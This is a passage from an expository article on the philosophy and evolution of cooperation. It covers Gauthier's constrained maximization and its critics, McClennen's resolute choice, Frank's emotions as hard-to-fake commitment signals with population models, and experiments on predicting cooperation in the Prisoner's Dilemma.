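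Threats are harder for Gauthier to set aside, because there may be nothing wrong with the person who makes them. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) describes a government facing a nuclear attack. It wants as little harm as possible to anyone, and the enemy can read its character well enough to see through a bluff, so its best hope is to sincerely intend to retaliate. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliation prevents nothing and only adds to the harm. But the intention was the best one to have, so Gauthier's principle implies that retaliation is rational. Parfit thought it was often irrational to carry out such threats, even when it was rational to become disposed to do so. Gauthier, who had defended retaliation in 1984, denied that the case was a counterexample. Some philosophers took his verdict on retaliation as a reason to reject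 his verdict on cooperation, since both follow from the same principle.

Parfit's most general objection, which he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, doesn't depend on examples. Gauthier recommends constraint because it maximizes utility. If rational acts are those that maximize utility, Bill should hand over the empty bag, and constrained maximization is the wrong theory of what to do. If rational acts are not those that maximize utility, the fact that a maximizer would choose to become constrained is no evidence for constrained maximization.

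Darwall thinks this objection succeeds against some of Gauthier's wording, since Gauthier sometimes argues that a maximizer choosing among dispositions would pick constraint. But Gauthier also calls that choice a "heuristic device", so Darwall thinks the argument can be read in a way that avoids the objection. On this reading, Gauthier starts from an ideal of the rational person, who has whichever dispositions best serve his ends, rather than from a theory of rational acts. He then derives the rationality of acts from what such a person would do.

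Darwall thinks this reading has its own difficulty. If a good character is one that yields the most utility, it is unclear why we shouldn't judge acts by their utility too. Rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules with the best consequences, has the same problem, because someone who cares about consequences can still ask why he should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Gauthier could define "rational" so that only acts expressing a good disposition qualify, but Bill could then ask whether he should do what is rational in that sense. If utility is the final standard, the natural answer is that he should do so only when it brings more utility.

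Darwall suggests giving up utility as the standard for character as well. Following Kant, he would call conduct rational if it accords with principles that rational agents would choose for everyone from an impartial standpoint. This removes the tension, but it also makes translucency matter much less, because giving would then be rational because it follows such a principle, rather than because Rose can read Bill.

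### Whether constraint is always the better disposition

The Inheritance Principle can help Gauthier only if constraint is the best disposition to have. The translucency condition dealt with this for people who sometimes misread each other, but Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, finds a problem even where everyone is transparent. Gauthier wanted a single argument that constraint is best for all transparent agents. Sobel argues that no such argument works, because the better disposition can differ between members of the same group.

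He illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma for three people, two constrained maximizers and one straightforward maximizer. If the two cooperate while the third defects, each of the two gets 3. If everyone defects, each gets 2, and someone who cooperates alone gets 1. Like the ten neighbours with their shared project, the two cooperate although they can see that the third will not. If one of them became straightforward, the other would see this and defect too, to get 2 rather than 1. Both would then get 2 instead of 3, so each has a reason to stay constrained. The third person has no such reason, because the others cooperate whatever his disposition is and he would only lose by becoming constrained.

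Transparency gives a person a reason to be constrained when someone else's cooperation depends on his disposition. Between two people it usually does, which is why Bill and Rose are a favourable case for Gauthier. In a larger group, the others' cooperation may not depend on every member's disposition.

Roh (2005), in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?*, also concludes that rational agents need not choose constraint. In further arguments, Gauthier reinterprets rationality and appeals to a rational being's ability to reflect critically on itself. Roh holds that these arguments fail too, as long as Gauthier keeps the maximizing conception of rationality.

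Sobel also questions the step from "useful" to "rational". Suppose someone is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it. It would be useful for him to stop wanting it. But he may still want it no matter how long he thinks about what wealth is and what it makes possible, and Sobel does not consider this desire irrational. For Sobel, a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on its object, leaving aside the effects of having the preference. He likewise denies that a disposition is rational just because having it is useful.

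### Whether this is still a Prisoner's Dilemma

The economist Ken Binmore argues that players who can read each other are no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, because in that game neither player's choice can influence the other's. If Rose's choice depends on what she sees in Bill, they are playing a different game, and their cooperation in it does not contradict the standard analysis.

Gauthier can concede most of this. MacIntosh describes Gauthier's game as having several stages, in which the players adopt dispositions, meet and try to read each other, may promise to cooperate, and are then separated to make their choices. MacIntosh adds that Gauthier's case for cooperation does not extend to a single-stage game in which players cannot influence each other beforehand. The whole game is therefore not an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but its last stage has the same payoffs as one, and Bill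 can still take 3 instead of 2.

McClennen describes a game that Binmore's charge fits better. Two players announce their choices to a referee and may revise them after hearing each other's. The referee carries out the choices only when both players stand by their last announcements. Nobody can defect on a cooperator, because the cooperator would hear of it and revise. Even a straightforward maximizer would cooperate, so the game doesn't raise the question Bill faces.

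### Keeping a resolution

McClennen calls his own solution resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on a plan and carries it out when the time comes, because he sees that people who do so fare better by their own standards. McClennen stresses that this is a matter of individual rationality, not of what would be rational for the group. Rational people who know they are dealing with other rational people "owe it to themselves" to cooperate.

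McClennen denies that a resolute person acts against his preferences. Apart from any plan, Bill would rather have two caps than one. But McClennen allows preferences among acts to depend on their context, and a resolute Bill who has planned an exchange with someone like himself prefers to give. He maximizes his preferences over the acts open to him, though not over the outcomes taken separately, so McClennen thinks it may be misleading to call him a constrained maximizer. Most theorists consider preferences that shift with context a sign of irrationality. McClennen replies that in some situations such preferences are useful and hence rational. Sobel rejects this inference from useful to rational.

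MacIntosh doubts that a resolution can make it rational to cooperate. If Bill still cares most about how many caps he ends up with, he has no reason to stick to his resolution once he is sure to get Rose's cap. MacIntosh also objects that the proposal doesn't justify becoming resolute on one's own, since a person who simply resolves to cooperate can be exploited by anyone who hasn't resolved to do the same.

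If translucency is good enough, it answers the complaint about exposure, because Bill can check whether Rose is resolute and make his own resolution conditional on that. But he must detect something different from what Gauthier describes. If rationality simply requires resolute choice, Bill needs to know only that Rose is rational in McClennen's sense, not that she also has a special cooperative character. People who accept the standard theory, however, are rational by their own standard and would still keep their caps, so Bill would have to be able to tell which kind of rationality Rose has.

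### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh's "two Gauthiers" are two accounts of what a constrained disposition is, and he finds support for both in *Morals by Agreement*. The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes Bill give regardless of what he wants at the time, or it might be a change in what he wants.

If a disposition is a mechanism, Gauthier's standard for dispositions undermines his argument. In the morning, constraint has the highest expected utility for Bill. Once Rose has sealed her bag, straightforward maximizing does, because it now brings him 3 instead of 2. If Bill can change his disposition, the principle that led him to adopt constraint now leads him to drop it. He then defects, and his act expresses a disposition that is rational by Gauthier's standard. MacIntosh later called this the "reversion problem". Rose can foresee it, so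 she will not trust Bill to begin with.

In the morning, Bill has good reason to want a disposition that he cannot drop, because no other kind would persuade Rose. But MacIntosh argues that permanence only guarantees that Bill will give. It doesn't provide a reason to do so in the afternoon, when he would be better off if he could escape. Giving would then be irrational and not really voluntary, even though it was rational to arrange for it. Parfit reaches the same conclusion about the drug, but it conflicts with Gauthier's aim of showing that people could comply with morality rationally and voluntarily.

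MacIntosh therefore recommends the other account. Bill should come to prefer, on balance, cooperating with people who share that preference. By his original preferences, the change is worth making because he gets 2 instead of 1. By his new preferences, giving is the best thing to do, and he has no reason to change back. Ordinary maximizing justifies both the change and the giving, so there is no need for a principle that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is. Bill's preference depends on what the other person prefers, not on what she does, so the two don't end up waiting for each other to act.

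The cap payoffs show how strong the new preference has to be. Suppose Bill attaches an extra value b to exchanging caps with someone who shares his preference. If he is certain that Rose will give, giving is worth 2 + b and keeping is worth 3, so b must be more than 1. If he thinks she shares the preference with probability s, and will give only if she shares it, then giving is worth s(2 + b) and keeping is worth 1 + 2s. Giving is better when s is greater than 1/b. With b = 1.5, he has to be more than two thirds sure of her. With b = 2, he gives whenever he thinks she is more likely than not to give, exactly as Gauthier's constrained maximizer would. A stronger preference can leave him worse off in the original payoffs, which were the reason for adopting it. With b = 3, he gives even when s is only 0.4, and his expected original payoff is then 0.8, less than the 1 he would get if both kept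 their caps.

On this proposal, translucency gives Bill his reason to change, because the change benefits him only if Rose can notice it. Translucency also lets him judge whether she shares the preference. It plays no part in justifying what he does with the bag, because by then he wants to give.

Darwall had seen a similar possibility. If rationality means satisfying whatever preferences one has, a person could simply prefer to keep his agreements, and it is unclear why Gauthier needed a new theory of rational action. But Darwall notes that this solution is not available to people who care about how well their lives go as a whole. Such a person may strongly want to cooperate today and still defect because defecting would be better for him in the long run. Rose would then need to know more than what Bill currently wants.

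Sobel says that if Bill acquires a preference for its effects, its usefulness cannot make it rational. In his 2013 article, MacIntosh replies to the related charge that revising one's aims in this way is bad faith. He considers a theory that requires people to do whatever advances their desires but forbids them to intend acts that would not. Arranging for someone to brainwash him into wanting to exchange caps would advance Bill's present desires, so the theory requires him to do it. MacIntosh thinks that the theory also forbids it, because the brainwashing would leave Bill with a forbidden intention. He concludes that nobody can consistently follow such a theory, and that a rational agent must be able to revise the desires themselves.

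This argument assumes that bringing about an irrational intention is also irrational. Parfit's drug example suggests otherwise, so someone who sides with Parfit need not find any conflict in the advice. The disagreement is about whether Bill's new preference is rational, but if he has it, he will give either way. That is enough to explain how cooperation is possible, but Gauthier wanted to show that it is rationally required.

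### Gauthier's later theories

After he stopped defending *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier proposed a different test in a 1994 article, *Assure and Threaten*. According to MacIntosh, Bill passes the new test if, in carrying out his intention, he can still expect to do better than if he had never formed it. Bill passes when he gives his cap, even though he could now get 3 by keeping it. He gets 2, and without his intention to reciprocate, Rose would have kept her cap and he would have got 1. The government that intends to retaliate fails, because once the attack has come, retaliation leaves it worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier therefore continued to defend cooperation but no longer defended retaliation.

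Gauthier's new theory has a drawback when players read each other imperfectly. In one of MacIntosh's cases, one player will make it 80% likely that she cooperates first, but only if the other makes it certain that he will cooperate second. With the cap payoffs, this commitment is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to Bill, compared with 1 without it. Under Gauthier's earlier theory, he should commit. But if Rose keeps her cap, he has to hand over his own knowing that he will end up with nothing, which is worse than if he had never committed. Gauthier acknowledged that his new theory forbids such commitments. It therefore rules out some agreements that would benefit both players on average.

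The reversion problem also remains. Once Rose has given, Bill would be even better off if he formed a new intention to keep his cap. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapse in this way cannot have the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees but thinks no way of deliberating can avoid the problem as long as the agent's aims stay the same.

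In 2013 Gauthier gave up constrained maximization for a theory based on Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, Gauthier (2013) distinguishes interactions in which maximizing leads people to such an outcome from those in which it doesn't. In the second kind, he argues, rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of each looking for the best reply to the others, and a social contract sets the terms. Hurley explains Gauthier's reasoning in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his collected papers of that name. If rational people could miss out on benefits that would have left nobody worse off, the theory on which they count as rational must be mistaken. Not confessing is then the rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that the other prisoner doesn't confess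 either.

Gauthier no longer requires acts or dispositions to maximize, so he no longer has to explain how a maximizing disposition can make a non-maximizing act rational. This also answers Roh's complaint that Gauthier's conclusions didn't fit his maximizing premise. But optimality alone does not require Bill to fill the bag. Of the four outcomes with the caps, only the one where both keep fails to be Pareto-optimal. If Rose gives and Bill keeps, he has 3 and she has 0, and she could gain only at his expense, so the argument about unclaimed benefits doesn't apply to him. On Gauthier's theory, Bill goes wrong by departing from an outcome that was better for both of them than both keeping, and that they could agree on as fair.

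The later essays say more about why Bill should care about that. Hurley reports that Gauthier compares morality to friendship. Someone who acts only for his own benefit cannot be a true friend, and so misses the benefits of friendship. Gauthier thinks the benefits of a moral life are likewise open only to people who treat a promise as a reason in itself. The comparison is less convincing for a single exchange between strangers, because a trader who breaks his promise still goes home with both caps.

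Translucency matters less in this theory than it did in 1986, when it was the reason constraint was advantageous. Now giving is rational because of the outcome that Bill and Rose can reach together, and Bill needs some assurance from reading Rose that she will play her part.

### Agents that reconsider and programs that do not

Gauthier regards the ability to reflect on one's standard of deliberation, and to change it, as central to being fully rational. The ability that lets Bill become a constrained maximizer in the morning also lets him reconsider in the afternoon. Rose therefore has to predict whether his disposition will last once he no longer needs it, and an honest intention at midday is only partial evidence that it will. An emotion that held him to the disposition would help, which is the mechanism Frank proposes.

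A program submitted in advance raises no such problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes an arrangement in which both players give their representatives the same instruction: cooperate if the opponent's instruction is identical to this one, and otherwise defect. If Bill and Rose both do this with their caps, each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's representative keeps her cap and he gets at most 1. He could write a program that cooperates until it has been trusted and then defects, but Rose's representative could find the extra lines in the code.

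The program is MacIntosh's permanent mechanism, but what made that mechanism unsuitable for Gauthier doesn't matter here, because nobody needs a program to act voluntarily or to have a reason for what it does. Only Bill's choice of which program to submit has to be justified, and ordinary maximizing justifies it, because it gets him 2 instead of 1. He may later wish he had taken both caps, but by then he has no choice left to make. This argument holds only if Bill cannot replace the program after Rose's representative has read it.

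## Frank's emotions as signals that are hard to fake

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), Frank uses "rational" and "self-interested" as synonyms, so in his sense Bill acts irrationally when he gives his cap and passes up a second one. Frank asks why people with such tendencies exist at all, if natural selection weeds out organisms that miss chances for gain. He answers that feelings such as guilt and anger change what a person will do when the moment comes, and that other people can often see this beforehand and so treat the person differently.

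### Anger, guilt and commitment

Frank takes the problem from Schelling, who described a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but both know that she will have no reason to keep the promise once she is free, so he concludes that he must kill her. Schelling suggests that she confess something the kidnapper could use for blackmail or, if she has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of him. He can then believe her promise, because he could expose her secret if she broke it. Frank argues that some emotions commit people in a similar way without anyone arranging it.

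Frank uses a theft to illustrate how anger can deter. Jones owns a briefcase worth $200, and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it, Jones can press charges, which would get the briefcase back and send Smith to jail for 60 days. But the day in court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, and because he is about to move to a distant city, he has no reason to make an example of Smith. If Smith thinks Jones will press charges only when it pays to, he can steal the briefcase without fear. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious, and would give up a day's pay or even a week's to see him punished, he will leave the briefcase alone. Jones then keeps his property and never has to act on his anger.

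Anger makes threats believable, and guilt can do the same for promises. Frank's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma doubles the payoffs of the cap example. A player gets 6 for defecting on a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If Rose gives her cap, Bill gains 2 by keeping his. Suppose cheating her would also make him feel guilty, and the guilt would be as bad for him as losing 3. Keeping is then worth 3 to him and giving is worth 4, so he gives. If he feels no guilt about keeping his cap from someone who keeps hers, he will still refuse to give to a known defector.

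Frank's account resembles MacIntosh's proposal that Bill should acquire a preference for exchanging caps with like-minded people. But Bill doesn't choose to feel guilt for its usefulness, and he can't drop it once it stops being useful.

Guilt can also help people whose emotions nobody can read. Collins (2012) notes in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that emotional restraint matters most for people who give much more weight to present gains than to later ones. Because cheating brings immediate gains and the benefits of a good reputation take years to arrive, such people may cheat even when honesty would benefit them more in the long run. Guilt is unpleasant right away, so it can offset an immediate temptation.

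In a single exchange with no reputation at stake, however, guilt that nobody could see would only hurt Bill, who would get 4 where someone without guilt would get 6. Frank credits Schelling, Gauthier and the economists George Akerlof, Jack Hirshleifer and Amartya Sen with earlier work on how irrational dispositions can benefit the people who have them. He says that none of them dealt with whether and how other people notice these dispositions, and he considers his work on that question his contribution.

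### What makes a sign believable

A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But as Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust.

Frank's first condition for a credible signal is that it must be harder to fake than to show honestly. Saying "you can trust me" fails this test because a cheat can say it as easily as anyone else. Facial expressions do better because people don't fully control them. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, explain that researchers distinguish felt smiles from contrived ones by the action of a muscle around the eye. People who feel the emotion show it without trying, but faking it takes talent or practice. According to a 1989 review in The New York Review of Books, Frank also argues that people find it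 hard to suppress a blush or a shifty look, so a person who shows neither is more likely to be reliable.

The second condition is that the sign first evolved for some other purpose. The first person to blush when lying can't have gained anyone's trust by it, because nobody yet knew what a blush meant. The trait must have persisted for some other reason until others learned to read it. Reed and DeScioli describe one possible origin, Darwin's theory that emotional expressions mainly prepare the face to deal with physical challenges. Once an expression regularly accompanies a feeling, observers can use it to predict behaviour. This origin also helps explain why faking is difficult, since the expression is part of the bodily reaction and not a separate display that anyone could copy.

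### The population model

Frank tests the idea on a population of cooperators and defectors who pair off and play. Whichever type earns more becomes more common. He counts only material payoffs, so he leaves out the unpleasantness of guilt. When Frank's cooperators distrust a partner, they look for someone else, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizers stay and defect.

Let h be the share of cooperators. If the two types look alike, people pair off at random. A cooperator then expects 4h, and a defector expects 6h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 4h. A defector expects 2 more than a cooperator at every value of h, so cooperators die out and everyone ends up with 2.

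Now suppose that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead, as in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching summary of Frank's work. Cooperators deal only with each other and get 4. Defectors have to deal with each other and get 2, so this time the defectors die out. Cooperators win even if they are very rare at first, as long as they can find each other. In Gauthier's calculation, where people met at random, a rare constrained maximizer gained almost nothing from being readable.

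Frank's main case lies between these two. A cooperator can tell the types apart, but only by scrutinizing potential partners at a cost of 1. If she does, she finds another cooperator and gets 4 − 1 = 3, while taking the first partner who comes along gives her an expected payoff of 4h. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile when 4h < 3, that is, when cooperators make up less than 75% of the population.

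| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Scrutinize | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | Take their chances | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up 60% of the population, defectors find none to exploit, so they earn less and their share shrinks. At 90%, cooperators do better without scrutiny, earning 3.6 instead of 3. But defectors can then exploit them and earn more than they do, so the share of cooperators falls until it is back at 75%, where scrutiny becomes worthwhile again. According to *Explaining Tastes*, the instructor's manual for a chapter of Frank's microeconomics textbook, students tend to understand why cooperators stop scrutinizing others but not why the population then returns to 75%.

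When exactly 75% of the population are cooperators, they do equally well whether or not they scrutinize potential partners. The population can stay at 75% if a third of the cooperators, a quarter of the whole population, don't scrutinize. A defector then meets one of these trusting cooperators a quarter of the time and gets 6, and otherwise ends up with another defector and gets 2, for an average of 3. Cooperators and defectors both earn 3 in this model, more than the 2 they would get if all defected but less than the 4 they would get if all cooperated.

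If scrutiny costs c, it stops being worthwhile when 4h = 4 − c, so the balance is at h = 1 − c/4. A cost of 0.4 gives 90% cooperators, and a cost of 1.6 gives 60%. The share of cooperators falls gradually to one half as the cost rises to 2. Above that, cooperators who pay for scrutiny end up with less than the payoff of 2 that defectors get from each other, so cooperators die out.

*Explaining Tastes* uses payoffs of 8, 6, 4 and 0 with the same scrutiny cost of 1. Scrutinizing cooperators get 5, and the population balances when 5/6 of it cooperates. In a variation, two defectors who meet get 5.5 each instead of 4, which is more than scrutinizing cooperators get, so cooperators disappear. Recognizing one another protects cooperators only if the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection exceeds the cost of recognition.

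### Blurred signs

A cooperator who scrutinizes others in this model never misjudges them. In a simple variation, reading signs doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, but the signs are unreliable. Suppose 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors show the sign of a cooperator. People with the sign deal only with each other, which leaves the rest to do the same. If half the population are cooperators, 90% of people with the sign are cooperators, compared with 10% of those without it. A cooperator's expected payoff is then 3.28 and a defector's is 2.72, so cooperators become more common.

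The cooperators' share of the population stops growing at about 83%. By then, more than a third of the people without the sign are cooperators, so defectors who lack it can often exploit someone. If the cooperators' share falls below about 17%, they die out, because more than a third of the people who show the sign are then defectors. The table gives the limits for other error rates, with the share of cooperators who show the sign fixed at 90%.

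| Defectors who show the sign | Cooperators become more common if their share is |
|---|---|
| 5% | between 8% and 87% |
| 10% | between 17% and 83% |
| 15% | between 29% and 77% |
| 20% or more | never |

Even with quite accurate signs, a few scattered cooperators can't get cooperation started, as in Gauthier's calculation. The last row also shows that if a fifth of defectors can pass for cooperators, cooperators do no better than defectors, whatever their share of the population, even though the sign is still far better than a guess.

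### Mimics

Defectors would like to show the sign too, but they can't all do so, partly because the sign comes with the feeling. Someone born without a capacity for guilt will usually lack its outward signs as well, so a successful mimic has to produce the signs without the feeling.

Frank's first condition, that faking the sign must reduce a player's payoff more than showing it honestly does, is too weak for these payoffs. The difference has to exceed the 2 that a player gains by defecting. Suppose that everyone trusts anyone who shows the sign, that showing it honestly reduces a player's payoff by k, and that faking it reduces the payoff by f. If mimics are a share m of the people who show it, a cooperator can expect 4(1 − m) − k, and a mimic can expect 6(1 − m) + 2m − f. The mimic's expected payoff minus the cooperator's is 2 − (f − k), whatever the value of m. Mimics therefore take over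 if f − k is less than 2, and die out if it is more than 2.

If faking becomes easy enough to pass that threshold, people stop paying attention to the sign, and nobody gains by copying it. Collins attributes to Frank the argument that people wouldn't use emotions as signals if they were easy to copy, so our reliance on them suggests that they are hard to fake. But we might rely on them out of habit, or because they were once hard to fake.

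Cooperators can also respond to better fakes by looking more closely, which takes more effort. In Frank's scrutiny model, raising the cost of this effort from 1 to 1.5 lowers the share of cooperators from 75% to 62.5%. Mimics don't take over as long as the cost stays below 2, because cooperators become more careful when mimics become more common.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between scrutiny and manipulation. Frank had argued that evolution will favor scrutiny more strongly the more harm cheats do. By the same reasoning, it should favor manipulation more strongly the more there is to gain by cheating. The two abilities may improve together without either getting ahead, but nothing guarantees this.

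Collins doubts that faking is as hard as Frank needs it to be, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Perhaps cheats don't spread because people usually find them out eventually, and cheating someone once ruins their reputation. In that case, Collins says, reputation matters more than the signal. Frank can reply that his model predicts some successful cheats, so the existence of psychopaths alone doesn't refute it. But if a talent for faking is heritable and has little downside, the model also implies that it should spread, so Frank still has to explain why it hasn't.

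Experiments give mixed evidence. In one study that Reed and DeScioli review, participants talked freely before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers coded their facial expressions from video. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, which fits Frank's theory. However, both felt and contrived smiles predicted cooperation, so the harder-to-fake smile was not the only useful clue. The players who saw the smiles weren't clearly more cooperative in return, although some other studies have found that they are. Reed and DeScioli suggest that these players may have doubted the smile, or may have believed it and seen a chance to exploit a cooperator. In Frank's model a cooperator can avoid such people by choosing her partner, but the participants here were already paired.

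An experiment on anger used an online bargaining game in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole dollar. Before the proposal, the responder sent a written demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, probably because proposers already believed she would reject any lower offer. Anger thus made a doubtful threat more credible. But the responder was an actress trained to show a genuine angry expression, and her message was preset. The experiment supports Frank's claim that people treat anger as a sign of commitment, but also shows that a trained person can produce the sign on request.

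### Which behaviour the theory explains

Frank's examples of unselfish behaviour range from tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again to jumping into icy water to save a stranger. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books finds his account "slippery" because he sometimes argues that other writers exaggerate how much material benefit motivates people, and sometimes that people gain material benefits indirectly. The reviewer makes a similar complaint about Frank's use of "rational", which sometimes means calculating self-interest and sometimes covers the advantages of not calculating.

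Frank's two claims can both be true if the first is about what moves Bill to give his cap and the second is about why people who are moved in this way haven't died out. *Virtue is a Grace*, an essay in Prospect, treats the distinction between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward as the key to Frank's theory. Someone who acts from guilt or sympathy need not have the eventual benefit in mind, and might not get it if he did.

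The distinction doesn't help with every example, though. The review cites the case of a gunman who shot dead three television technicians in Manhattan in 1982 when they tried to rescue a woman from him. One bad outcome doesn't refute a claim about average benefits, but Frank's population model concerns people who can choose whom to deal with, and a rescuer has no such choice. If sympathy benefits people by making them welcome partners elsewhere, those gains have to outweigh the occasional disaster, and the model doesn't show that they do.

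### Prisoner's Dilemma or assurance game?

Other critics have focused on the game theory. Joseph Harrington published a comment on the 1987 paper in the *American Economic Review* in 1989, and Frank replied. In *Why Cooperate*, Binmore (2006) treats Frank's theory as a revival of Gauthier's, since both hold that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions. He admits he is somewhat weary of seeing the idea return after he thought its opponents had refuted it.

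Ross and Dumouchel's *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (2004) develops this criticism. They argue that Frank is committed to a version of constrained maximization, and they agree with Binmore that nobody can give a consistent mathematical account of games that allow it. But they think Frank has found something real about emotions and misdescribed it. On their view, emotions can commit people in assurance games, where neither player is tempted to exploit a cooperator, but not in Prisoner's Dilemmas.

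They also reject Frank's idea that an emotion is an internal state that others detect. They regard emotions as social signals whose meaning depends on conventions that have evolved in a culture. People can use these signals to settle what Ross and Dumouchel call "game determination" problems, which are about which game they are going to play. Bill and Rose might treat their meeting as an exchange between friends or as a chance for each to get the better of the other. If Bill's warmth and Rose's response settle that they are exchanging as friends, each can cooperate without having to resist temptation.

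This disagreement is partly about what the payoffs represent. If we measure them in caps, Bill and Rose are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each would feel guilty about cheating a cooperator, and we subtract 3 from the cheater's payoff for that guilt, the game looks like this.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. Bill does best by giving if Rose gives and by keeping if she keeps. If q is the chance that she gives, giving is worth 4q to him and keeping is worth 2 + q, so he should give when q is above 2/3. Frank can therefore accept that emotions make cooperation possible by turning the dilemma into an assurance game. His theory would still explain why cooperation survives when the material payoffs, which decide what evolves, are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

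Ross and Dumouchel's account has an advantage where the players' interests already agree. Nobody gains by faking the signal in an assurance game, so a conventional signal is enough, even if it is easy to send. But this helps Bill only if Rose has the preferences in the table. If she feels no guilt, her payoff for keeping when he gives is 6, and she has reason to use the conventional signs of friendship. Bill then needs evidence about what she is like, which Frank's hard-to-fake signs were supposed to provide. Frank defended his view in the same journal issue, and Ross and Dumouchel answered with *Sincerity is Just Consistency*.

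### Guilt when one player moves first

More recent evolutionary work suggests that the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma may not be the best game for studying the origin of guilt. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* recommends games in which one player moves after the other. In a trust game, for example, one player hands over something valuable and hopes for a fair return. Behaviour that looks irrational at the last step can evolve in these games because it affects what others do earlier. The mechanism does not require repeated encounters or a population divided into groups that keep to themselves. The paper argues that it accounts for honesty and sincerity as well as anger and vengefulness. It may also explain why other animals have not evolved similar moral feelings, even those that interact as often as we do and live in similarly structured populations.

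The caps show why the order of moves matters. Suppose Bill moves first and Rose sees his move. If she feels no guilt, he keeps his cap, just as Hume's farmer held back his help, and they get 2 each. If she would feel guilty enough about cheating him to give in return, and he can see this, he gives and they get 4 each. Bill doesn't need a conscience to do this, because 4 is more than 2. A guilt-prone person can therefore benefit even if everyone else is entirely selfish. In Frank's model, by contrast, a cooperator gains only if she finds another cooperator.

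A lone guilt-prone person could therefore start the process, but only if others read her very accurately. Bill's payoff is 4 if Rose returns the favour and 0 if she doesn't, so he gives only if he thinks she is more likely than not to return it. If 1% of people are guilt-prone and 90% of them show a sign of it, Bill can trust the sign only if fewer than about nine in a thousand of the others show it too. If half the population is guilt-prone, he can trust it as long as fewer than 90% of the others show it. Visible guilt can thus evolve more easily here than in Frank's model, but the first guilt-prone people still need a sign that almost nobody else can produce.

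Few researchers have taken this approach. In a blog post for Cambridge University Press, one researcher recalls finding Frank's book convincing but then writing papers about Prisoner's Dilemmas anyway, and suggests that the appeal of simple models may be one reason. Frank also ran an experiment on whether people can predict which of their partners will cooperate.

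## How well people predict who will cooperate

Frank ran his experiment with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, and they published it as *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 strangers into groups of three and explained the Prisoner's Dilemma to them. Each group talked for half an hour, knowing that each member would then play one round with each of the others. The players could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. They then made their choices and predicted what the other two would do. The payoffs were the cap payoffs in dollars.

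The players' 198 predictions were more accurate than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, consider this a stricter test than most research on first impressions uses. Psychologists often check a judgement of someone only against other people's judgements or against what that person says about himself. In this study, the players predicted a choice with money at stake, and anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it.

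### Allowing for the share who cooperate

A high rate of correct predictions may involve no skill. Suppose 75% of players cooperate, and Rose predicts cooperation from 80% of them, whom she picks at random. Her predictions will be correct for 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the players. Researchers therefore have to compare a predictor's accuracy with that of random guesses that predict cooperation equally often. In one of the experiments by Sparks and colleagues, players who already knew each other made correct predictions 70% of the time, while such guesses would have been correct 74.5% of the time.

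Sparks and colleagues measure accuracy with an odds ratio, which compares predictions about cooperators with predictions about defectors. If Rose predicts cooperation from 80% of those who cooperate, the odds are 4 to 1. If she also predicts it from two thirds of those who defect, the odds for them are 2 to 1, and the odds ratio is 2. Guessing gives an odds ratio of 1 however many people cooperate.

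### Replications

Jeannette Brosig, in *Identifying Cooperative Behavior* (2002), had players talk in pairs for ten minutes and predict their partners' choices. Her payoffs were 40, 24, 8 and −8 in laboratory money, with equal steps of 16, so the game has the same proportions as the cap example. She too found players could predict better than chance, even when she left out predictions about people who had said they would defect. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt reported another successful replication in 2012.

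Sparks and colleagues then ran three experiments. They also reanalysed Brosig's data because she had treated several predictions by the same person as independent.

| Experiment | Players | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 198 | 30 minutes, threes | Above 1 |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.0) |
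| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt | 158 | 158 | 10 minutes, pairs | Above 1 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, threes or fours | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, threes | 2.2 (1.03 to 4.6) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, pairs or threes | 4.0 (1.7 to 9.5) |

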